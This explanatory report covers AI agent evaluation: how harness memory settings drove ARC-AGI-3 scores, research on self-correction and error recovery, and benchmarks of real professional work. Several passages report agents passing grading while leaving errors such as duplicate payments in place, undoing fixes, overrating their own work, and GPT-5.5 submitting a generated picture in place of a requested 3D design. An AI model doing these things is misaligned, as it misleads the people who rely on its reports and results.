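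The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells. If each cell takes one character, the limit leaves room for about 42 pictures, and some moves produce several. The model could therefore lose its record of the first level while still playing the same game.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning from one move to the next and using compaction instead of deletion. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and did not give a separate score for each change.

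According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted such settings as fair if the company offered them to all its customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He thought they might put companies on an unequal footing, but found this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the 55 hidden games in its standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses, and in the "Provider Adapter", which preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize repeated the test at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

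| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures that most reports quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

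Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. This is probably because much of the extra reasoning in the standard harness went into rediscovering what the model had already worked out. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, and at maximum effort it cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the standard harness.

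The bottom row complicates OpenAI's explanation. A model set to no reasoning should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. A good part of the gain probably comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the record, including compaction. ARC Prize does not explain why Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. Perhaps with no reasoning it did more of its work in the visible replies, which that harness kept.

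The standard run measures how well a model plays when it has to choose what to write down and loses the rest of its thinking, while the adapter run lets it return to that thinking. The adapter run is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who had no scratch pad but kept their thoughts between moves.

### A milestone, but not AGI

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even once they could finish the games. They found instead that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out how a game behaves, and they called Astra's result a major milestone for that reason.

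They did not call it AGI, partly because the games are small, their rules never change at random, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most problems outside a game. ARC Prize had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and 55 grid games sample few of those. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra fell well short.

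Cost is another difference, although it isn't included in the score. The run at maximum effort with the adapter cost about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

The most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects TNW's earlier coverage and points out that these scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large gain for a model released about two months later, and the harness cannot explain it.

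Other companies' models have since caught up. The first row of the table repeats GPT-6 Astra's best scores from September. The other rows combine scores from ARC Prize's results page with the standard-harness scores that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports from the foundation's end-of-year results:

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
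| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in November, is listed at 99.1%. The results page does not label the harness, but the higher figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores Faisal gives.

The models rank differently depending on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads when it uses its developer's memory features, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads without such features. Claude Fable 5.2 loses only about 17 points when it has to rely on its own notes, compared with 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. A company that plans to run a model in its own simple harness would learn more from the left-hand column, because the scores in the right-hand column are now too close together to separate the best models.

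### Does the harness's memory count?

ARC Prize at first excluded harnesses from its official scores, and its own tests supported this decision. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that a harness built by people who have seen some of the games can contain strategies that suit those games and fail on others, in which case the score partly measures the researchers' intelligence.

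In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and took this as evidence that system design can matter as much as the model. But the 100% comes from the public games, while the 30% matches the model's official score on the harder hidden games. ARC Prize had already released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little such a score proves.

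Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system. They note that separating a model from its tools is difficult in practice, and that the human brain also consists of connected modules, none of which we exclude when judging a person's intelligence. For memory, they want evaluators to measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately, regardless of the mechanism. On this view, hidden reasoning that a harness returns to the model is part of the system's memory.

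They also note that this approach goes wrong when a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, because the test then measures its searching rather than its memory. They propose giving the people in the comparison the same tools. ARC Prize faced this problem when it tested Astra in a third harness, which let the model write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the patrols and a third to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no computer to program.

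Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept every mechanism for retaining what a model has learned. They argue that using a large context window in place of stored memory is inefficient and can give a false impression of generality. A user who pastes a company's entire codebase into the window gets useful answers, but the model has to process it all again next time. Filling the window can also overload the model's ability to attend to what matters. They make a similar complaint about systems that look up documents in a database. These systems retrieve facts but do not build up experience of the person or project they work with.

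They suggest that real storage might be a small module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings in response to experience. Such a module would also be an addition to the original model, so they object less to added parts than to parts that leave the system no more experienced than before.

The dispute is easier to resolve if evaluators ask where the remembered content came from. The Provider Adapter gave Astra no information about the games. It returned the model's own reasoning and a shortened record of its play, using features that any OpenAI customer can switch on. Evaluators can reasonably credit the 99.9% to the system those customers can assemble. A harness that includes its designers' knowledge of the games is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, although it may be worth paying for.

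The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first added to a model and OpenAI later built into o1. If companies build in memory features the same way, "the model alone" will include abilities that evaluators now credit to the harness. Anyone comparing AGI claims from different years would have to allow for that.

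### What happens as the record grows

When a record is too long for the model's context window, a harness can delete the oldest part, summarise it, or store the whole record outside the window for the model to search. Deletion removes the start of the task, which often contains the instructions. A summary keeps something from every stage but may drop a detail that later matters. A searchable record loses nothing, but the agent has to realise there is something to look for.

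OpenAI compared the first two in its experiment with Sol, though it changed the treatment of reasoning at the same time. A harness that deletes only when the window is full keeps the window nearly full for much of the task, whereas compaction frees up space. OpenAI says that working with a nearly full window can slightly impair performance. This fits the word-list experiment by Sinha, Arun and colleagues, in which models' accuracy on each step fell as a task went on, even though the steps were no harder.

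The Duke team's harness kept a searchable record of the model's history. The model wrote short programs to find and process parts of that record, and it solved all three of the public games available at the time in about as many actions as people needed. The software company Symbolica divided the work among several agents. One kept the overall plan and never played, while the others played and sent back short summaries. This system also solved all three games. Three games are too few to show which design is better, and both teams could study them in advance. But Alexis Fox and colleagues, who built the Duke harness, later won first place for research papers in ARC Prize's 2026 competition with a method that gives a model its full history to search.

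A model can also get better at long tasks while getting worse at reasoning over long texts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra was worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long contexts, according to TNW, though it was far better at ARC Prize's games. An agent that keeps short, accurate notes may rarely need to reason over a long text. Astra's notes were unusually compact. It invented a shorthand for each game, and an entry such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded the next moves of two coloured mechanisms in order.

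An agent can take good notes only if it recognises what will matter later. Almost everything relevant in a game is on the screen, but in an office, a customer's remark in the first hour may become important only on the third day, after a summary has left it out. ARC Prize's results do not show how often Astra would keep such a remark.

### Learning that lasts into the next task

None of these scores measures continual learning. Each game is new to the system, and ARC Prize designed the games so that solving one would be little help with another. Its developers checked whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This design keeps memorised answers from inflating the scores, but an agent that remembered earlier games very well would also gain little from doing so.

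The same games could test lasting learning if agents played them twice. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes the number of actions people need on a first attempt from the number they would need if they already understood the game. The difference is the number of actions spent exploring. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a game that a player who knew the rules could finish in 80. An evaluator could end the session and give the agent the same game the next day. If it needs about 80 actions, it has kept what it learned, but if it needs 200 again, it has kept nothing useful. To distinguish understanding from a memorised list of moves, the evaluator could rearrange the level and leave the rules unchanged.

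The direct evidence on deployed models is discouraging but limited. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage, which covered new associations, the gist of stories and events, and exact wording. Forrester's analysts found that Astra still lost what it had learned when a run ended. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from what is in the context window, and that they would need to retain new skills to behave robustly.

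Researchers can change a model after its main training. In ARC Prize's 2024 competition, the best results came from "test-time training", which adjusts a model's internal settings using the examples in the test itself. It reached 53.5% on the hidden puzzles of the first ARC set, compared with about 20% for the 2020 winner. This shows that a model can learn from a handful of examples. An agent that serves a business for a year faces a harder problem, because it has to learn from thousands of experiences without losing older skills or permanently learning a customer's mistake.

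For now, companies that want an agent to improve from one task to the next mostly have to rely on saved notes. Notes can work well for facts and rules, but they are less suited to skills that people learn through practice and find hard to write down, such as judging which customers will pay late.

### A test with one correction

Anyone with access to an agent can test its retention by correcting it once and checking whether it applies the correction later. Hendrycks and colleagues include a similar test in their definition of AGI, in which a system must apply a user's correction consistently, without reminders, and only where it is relevant.

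The correction should be a rule that the agent could not guess. Suppose an agent books deliveries to account 14, and the user wants those from the Leeds warehouse to go to account 40. The test could run as follows:

1. Before correcting the agent, give it ten deliveries from Leeds and ten from elsewhere, and record the accounts it chooses.
2. Tell it the rule once, then give it another mixed batch.
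3. Give it enough unrelated work to trigger compaction, then a third batch with no reminder.
4. Start a new session the next day and give it a fourth batch.
5. Delete any notes or memories that the product has saved, start another session and repeat.

The deliveries from elsewhere matter because an agent that books everything to account 40 would otherwise get a perfect score. An agent that passes step 2 and fails step 3 has probably lost the rule in compaction, which the user can confirm if the product shows the summary. If it passes step 4 and fails step 5, the rule was in the saved notes and the model itself did not change. Many buyers will accept that, as long as nobody clears the notes.

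One rule is too few to judge an agent by, so the user should repeat the test with unrelated corrections. An agent that retains 20 out of 20 could still have a true failure rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). A payroll department would want a longer test before it stopped checking the agent's work.

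## Testing whether an agent corrects its own mistakes

In the delivery test, the user spots the wrong account and supplies the right one. An agent working alone has to find and fix its own mistakes without damaging anything that already works.

Self-correction combines four abilities: noticing an error, locating it, repairing it and leaving correct work alone. A model can be good at one and poor at another. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark that places agents in tasks that have already gone wrong, found them fairly good at locating errors but much weaker at revising the plan. Leaving correct work alone is the easiest ability to overlook, because a test that contains only mistakes cannot measure it.

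The result also depends on where the agent gets its evidence. The failing refund test in the checkout repair was external feedback, which is information from outside the model, such as an error message, a search result or a customer's complaint. Without external feedback, the model can only reread its work and decide whether to change it, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction.

An agent cannot find every error by reflection alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference in a bibliography. An entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year looks the same whether or not the paper exists, so the agent cannot check it by rereading the document and has to search for the paper.

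### When correction makes things worse

Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never repairs an error, its chance of finishing without one is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Now suppose the agent reviews each step once and repairs 80% of its errors. Only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, so the chance becomes:

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

But a review can also spoil correct work. Suppose it turns 1% of correct steps into wrong ones. A step now ends up right if it was right at first and survived the review, or if it was wrong and the agent repaired it:

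0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.9881

0.9881¹⁰⁰ ≈ 30%

This agent would make fewer errors without the review. In 100 steps, it gets 99 right and one wrong on average. The review fixes 80% of errors but spoils 1% of correct steps, so on average it removes 0.8 errors and adds 0.99.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that any unrepaired error ruins the task. For real work, these assumptions are too pessimistic in some ways. An agent can often repeat a failed search without harm, and errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so more of the other tasks are free of errors than the formula predicts.

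Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the general condition for a review to raise accuracy. If p is the share of work that was right beforehand, R the share of errors repaired and S the share of correct work spoiled, the review helps only when:

R > S × p / (1 − p)

The multiplier p / (1 − p) is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The agent in the example would need to repair 99% of its errors to break even. Revision habits that help a weak model can therefore harm a strong one.

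More rounds of review would not return the agent to the 99% accuracy it had before reviewing its answers. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the share of wrong answers corrected in each round (R) and the share of right answers made wrong (S) stay fixed, accuracy moves towards R / (R + S), whatever its starting value. With R at 80% and S at 1%, that limit is 98.8%.

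### Reflection before and after reasoning models

Early language models often failed this test. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models improved when asked to review their answers and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

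Other researchers had reported large gains from the same kind of prompting. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to hidden external feedback, because the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%, since revision stopped before the model could change an answer that was already right.

You can't tell from accuracy alone what went wrong when GPT-4 reviewed its answers unaided. Reitich points out that it had 191 of 200 right before the first round and 183 afterwards. It must have changed between eight and 17 correct answers to wrong ones, depending on how many of its nine original errors it fixed, which could be anywhere from none to all.

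Reasoning models, which have since replaced those models, do much of their checking before they answer, and reinforcement learning has strengthened this tendency. During the training that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's output. A model can produce such words without fixing anything, so an experiment with planted errors is better evidence. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models by inserting mistakes into their reasoning. Every model except R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy, though all of them sometimes recovered.

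Checks made after the answer have been less useful. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the extra checking that R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, often did after reaching an answer. R1's checks fixed five failed answers, all by correcting the format, while QwQ's fixed none and made three correct answers fail. *First Try Matters* (2025) similarly found that training on examples with more reflection mainly made models' first answers more accurate and did little to help them correct wrong ones.

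Models may fail to correct errors they are able to repair. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fixed a mistake presented as someone else's work but missed the same mistake when it was presented as part of their own output. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models, and adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%. Because "Wait" contains no information about the mistake, these models must already have had much of what they needed to repair it.

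Reflection works best when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT, a logic problem that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. These values are hard to find but easy to check. One round of revision raised Mistral Large's score from 35% to 65% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

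Revision can lower a strong model's accuracy even when the model corrects a much larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. Zhang (2026) reports in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* that Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 of 1,319 mathematics problems right. On revision, it corrected 27 of its 99 errors (27%) but made 31 correct answers wrong (2.5%), for a net loss of four. Zhang limited the length of the model's reasoning, so it might do better with a higher limit. Revision also lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models that Zhang tested on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

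Newer models still change some correct answers to wrong ones when they review their work. *SIRIS* (2026) asks models whether a research recommendation holds up when the simulator behind it contains errors, then has them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. GPT-6 Astra improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations it had first rejected.

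### How one error leads to another

When an agent misses an error, the error usually stays in the record the agent reads before its next step. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this makes further errors more likely, using their running-total task. They replaced a model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Models that did not reason before answering made more mistakes as the share of wrong totals in their history rose. Even very large models, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, did worse after one with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of errors. For these models, a missed error makes later mistakes more likely.

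Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed about as accurate when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This does not show that they corrected those answers, since their reasoning did not refer back to them. The scoring also counted a step as correct if the model properly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong. The models were better at avoiding new errors, which is useful, but an agent keeping a company's accounts would also have to fix the old ones.

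For models without thinking, removing earlier answers from the record reduced the problem, while instructions to verify each answer did not fully solve it. Deleting a faulty record works when each step doesn't depend on earlier ones, but in a software project the faulty code remains after the record of writing it is deleted.

### Recovery in agents that act

Agents act on websites, files and accounts, so they get more external feedback than a model answering a question. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,403 errors in recordings of agents at work. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its desktop errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

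Agents usually recognised an error within about a step, but the time they needed to repair it varied much more. Recoveries typically took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one took 78. In one recording, an agent searching for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

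Partial recovery was not associated with better results than no recovery. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Easy tasks may produce errors that are easy to fix, so the higher completion rate with full recovery does not prove that recovery caused the success. But it fits the assumption that one unrepaired error often ruins a task.

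Agents recover much less often from errors that look like success. For example, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message that the change went through. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated phone, banking and other software tasks. They restored the exact state after each error and had other models carry on from there, with four levels of help. To recover completely, a model had to fix the error, finish the task, leave protected data intact and, if there was a user, tell them about the error.

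| Help given | GPT-6.1 Sol: error fixed | GPT-6.1 Sol: complete recovery | All 12 models: error fixed | All 12 models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an error occurred | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the best of the 12. For most of the others, learning that an error existed, or even which action had caused it, made almost no difference, whereas a single word led to many repairs in the blind-spot experiment. Correcting a sentence only requires writing a better one, but an agent that has changed the wrong account has to work out what it changed, find a permitted way to undo it and then finish the original job.

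The low percentages partly reflect a hard set of errors. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 could not be fixed with the available tools, and they did not know whether another 57 could. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered completely from 54% of the fixable errors it faced. Open-weight models made the original errors, so GPT-6.1 Sol might have avoided many of them. The study included no Claude or Gemini models. Because it tested models on a selected set of lasting errors, it does not measure how many of an agent's everyday mistakes go uncorrected.

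It also exposes a weakness in ordinary pass-or-fail tests. In one of the three groups of tasks, models passed 84 runs but left the original error in place in 40 of them. Some of those runs ended with a duplicate payment still on the account. A score based only on whether an agent finished, such as a time horizon, can miss this kind of damage if the grading doesn't include a check for it.

Some repairs also failed to last. In another group, models with a repair plan fixed the error in 84 runs and later undid the fix in 13 of them. When the researchers corrected the error before handing over the task, models still undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

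### Persisting with a wrong idea

An agent's mistaken theory of how something works can be harder to detect than a wrong click, because the agent uses that theory to interpret new evidence. ARC-AGI-3's games are good for finding such errors because nobody tells the player the rules. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and the models' explanations of their moves. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the hidden games and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%.

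In one game, Opus 4.7 acted on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character, and the approach happened to work well enough to finish the first level in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but the model kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. Passing the first level gave the model misleading external feedback, because it rewarded a wrong theory.

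GPT-5.5 more often had the right idea but didn't keep it. In a game based on mirrored movement, it described the mirror effect but went on comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of acting on it. Of the four abilities, Opus 4.7 failed at noticing an error and GPT-5.5 at leaving a correct idea unchanged. Both models scored close to zero, so their scores alone would not have shown this difference.

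AI coding tools read the recordings first, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's normal runs did not include its reasoning, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in which the model was asked to explain itself, and this request may have changed how it played. The standard harness did not keep a model's private reasoning from one move to the next, which may also have made it harder for the model to re-examine a theory.

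Evaluators can use the failures of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to decide what to look for, but those failures don't describe current models, since later ones, including GPT-6 Astra, did far better on the same test. A high score alone doesn't show that a model corrects itself well, because a model that guesses the rules correctly at the start has little to correct.

### What a sound test records

Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators record when a model makes a correct answer wrong, as well as when it fixes an error. They also recommend separating the feedback a model had in training from the information it has when it is used. For example, a model may have learned to fix programs using software tests, but it will have no such tests when it edits a contract.

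Suppose an agent enters 1,000 invoices and gets 30 wrong. The evaluator saves a copy of the entries and has the agent review them twice, starting from that copy each time, once by reflection alone and once with the bank statement.

| | Reflection alone | With the bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made in the first draft | 30 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 9 | 26 |
| Errors missed | 21 | 4 |
| Caught errors repaired | 6 | 24 |
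| New errors introduced | 8 | 1 |
| Errors at the end | 32 | 7 |

In both reviews, the agent repaired most of the errors it caught. In the review without the bank statement, it missed 21 errors and introduced more than it repaired. A company with these results should give the agent the statement or turn off the review.

Testing self-correction in a good agent takes many tasks, because the agent makes few errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that the most accurate of three models repaired the smallest share of its errors, 17%, and suggested that stronger models make deeper mistakes that are harder to fix. But that model made only 30 errors in 500 problems, so the 17% represents about five repairs. Evaluators can plant more errors, but planted errors often come with a failed command or a missing confirmation, which makes them easier for an agent to notice than its own.

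Lucky guesses can also look like repairs. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told models which of their answers to four-choice questions were wrong. A model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three will correct a third of its errors on average, without understanding any of them. A test of repair needs to compare results with this guessing rate, or use tasks with too many possible answers for guessing to work.

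An agent may fix a mistake in one task and repeat it in the next, so a repair doesn't necessarily show that the agent has improved. Duan and colleagues found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type in the same task, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. The first repair may have helped with the later ones, but it was part of the same recording, and some types of error may be easier to fix.

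Agents can save their corrections and reuse them in later tasks. Chen and colleagues describe Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and stores working skills in a library. This approach depends on the agent correctly judging which attempts succeeded. If Opus 4.7 had saved its mistaken theory about teleporting after passing the first level, it would have carried the mistake into later games.

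To test for self-improvement, an evaluator could let an agent work through 50 repairs and keep whatever notes or changes it makes, then give it and an untouched copy the same 50 new tasks. The agent has improved if its first drafts contain fewer errors than the copy's. If it makes as many errors as the copy and fixes them equally well, it has only been repairing its work.

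## Checking the claim against real work

Evaluators can only test self-correction on tasks where they already know the right answer. People who pay for work often don't know the right answer and may not have said clearly what they want, so an agent can do well in tests and still disappoint them.

Evidence about work can support three claims of very different strength. An agent does a task if it produces an acceptable result on one piece of work. It fills a job if it takes over all of a person's duties for months, including deciding what to do next. It changes employment if employers hire fewer or different people because of it. An agent might draft most of a solicitor's letters and be unable to do the solicitor's job, but the firm might still hire one fewer trainee because of it.

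### Why good test results may not carry over

Suppose the manager of an online clothes shop asks an agent to find out why customers are returning more orders. The goal is unclear, because the manager might want a chart for a meeting or a change that reduces returns. The agent also lacks some of the background. The shop changed suppliers in March and the new sizes run small, which everyone in the warehouse knows but nobody has written down. To learn this, the agent has to get an answer from a supervisor there who is slow to reply to email. Finally, no program can check the result. If the agent writes a convincing report that wrongly blames the delivery company, the manager may switch couriers and discover months later that returns have not fallen.

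Most benchmarks remove these difficulties. The agent gets a precise request and the files it needs, works alone, and hands in something graders can mark. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks of digital work outside programming. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

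Most long benchmark tests also stop when the agent reaches its goal and score only the final product, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests agents on running a business over a long period. They don't show whether the agent would use what happened one month to make better decisions the next.

The lack of an automatic check may also slow progress. Epoch AI found that AI had begun to improve faster on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without such checks.

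### Grading the whole piece of work

Software is useful for measuring how much automated tests miss, because people can review the same work that passed the tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time.

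METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts in full, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. By what METR calls a very rough estimate, a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing attempt, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

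A larger study by METR (2026) used reviewers with more authority. Four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into three open-source projects, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. The models wrote the changes to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and most had passed its automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

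Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, and METR used that figure as the baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke another part of the program or did not fix the problem.

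METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a change after reading the maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap can't be assumed to hold for current models. The gap is still a reason to ask whether a program or a prospective user graded the work behind any new score.

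### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, collected with the files the professionals delivered. The set contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder, or $600 each on average. They include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. In one project, the client sends a picture of an engagement ring and asks for a 3D model of it with a different cut of stone, along with realistic images of the new version in two colours of gold.

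Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1% because evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects by then, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). All these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

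Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the harness also improved. In the new harness, a second agent reviews each piece of work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because the working agents overrated their own output. This fits the earlier finding that models correct mistakes more readily when the work appears to be someone else's. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times the other models' limit, because it costs more to run.

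A company that ran Fable 5 on all 240 projects and threw away the failures would pay at most $150/0.158, or about $950, for each success. That is more than the average project's price, even before the company pays anyone to sort the good work from the bad. It could pay much less per success by using the agent only for the kinds of work the agent does well. An agent with an automation rate of 15.8% can therefore be commercially valuable and still fall far short of replacing freelancers in general.

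A second human freelancer would not match the first on every project, so 100% overstates ordinary human performance. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that other people had already accepted. But inconsistent grading probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 15.8% and 100%. The Center for AI Safety showed three of Fable 5's results, including the ring, and judged none of them acceptable as finished work.

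The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to match human evaluators on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, the brief called for an image of the 3D design, but GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The design itself was crude and had no surface textures. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this, and a client in a hurry might not have done so.

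The agents' success rate also did not fall as projects took people longer. Agents could not do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours. A 12-hour time horizon on METR's software tasks therefore does little to predict whether an agent can complete a 12-hour animation project.

### Office work and professional tasks

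OpenAI also published a benchmark of professional work in October 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, with tasks built from the work of professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. It found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of what they delivered. This looked far better for AI than the results of the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent at the time matched professionals on one project in 40.

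Both results can be right. Many Remote Labor Index projects require the agent to operate specialised design or video software, and agents are still weak at using computers. GDPval's tasks are also unusually clear. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark of long tasks in healthcare and finance, expert graders rated 89% of the 220 tasks in GDPval's public set as well specified. An employer whose staff produce documents from clear written requests has more reason to rely on GDPval than an architect does.

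Patwardhan and colleagues also analyse whether models overseen by a person could do this work more cheaply and quickly than experts. Their analysis treats the model as an aid to someone doing tasks. To fill the job itself, an agent would have to work without that person, or the employer would have to count the overseer's wages as part of the agent's cost.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests AI agents on clerical work that spans a company's software. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells tools for linking business applications, and they based the tasks on how customers use those tools. An agent may have to read an email, find the right customer record, follow a policy document and put a meeting in a calendar. It has to work out which software commands to use, and some of the records it finds are irrelevant or misleading.

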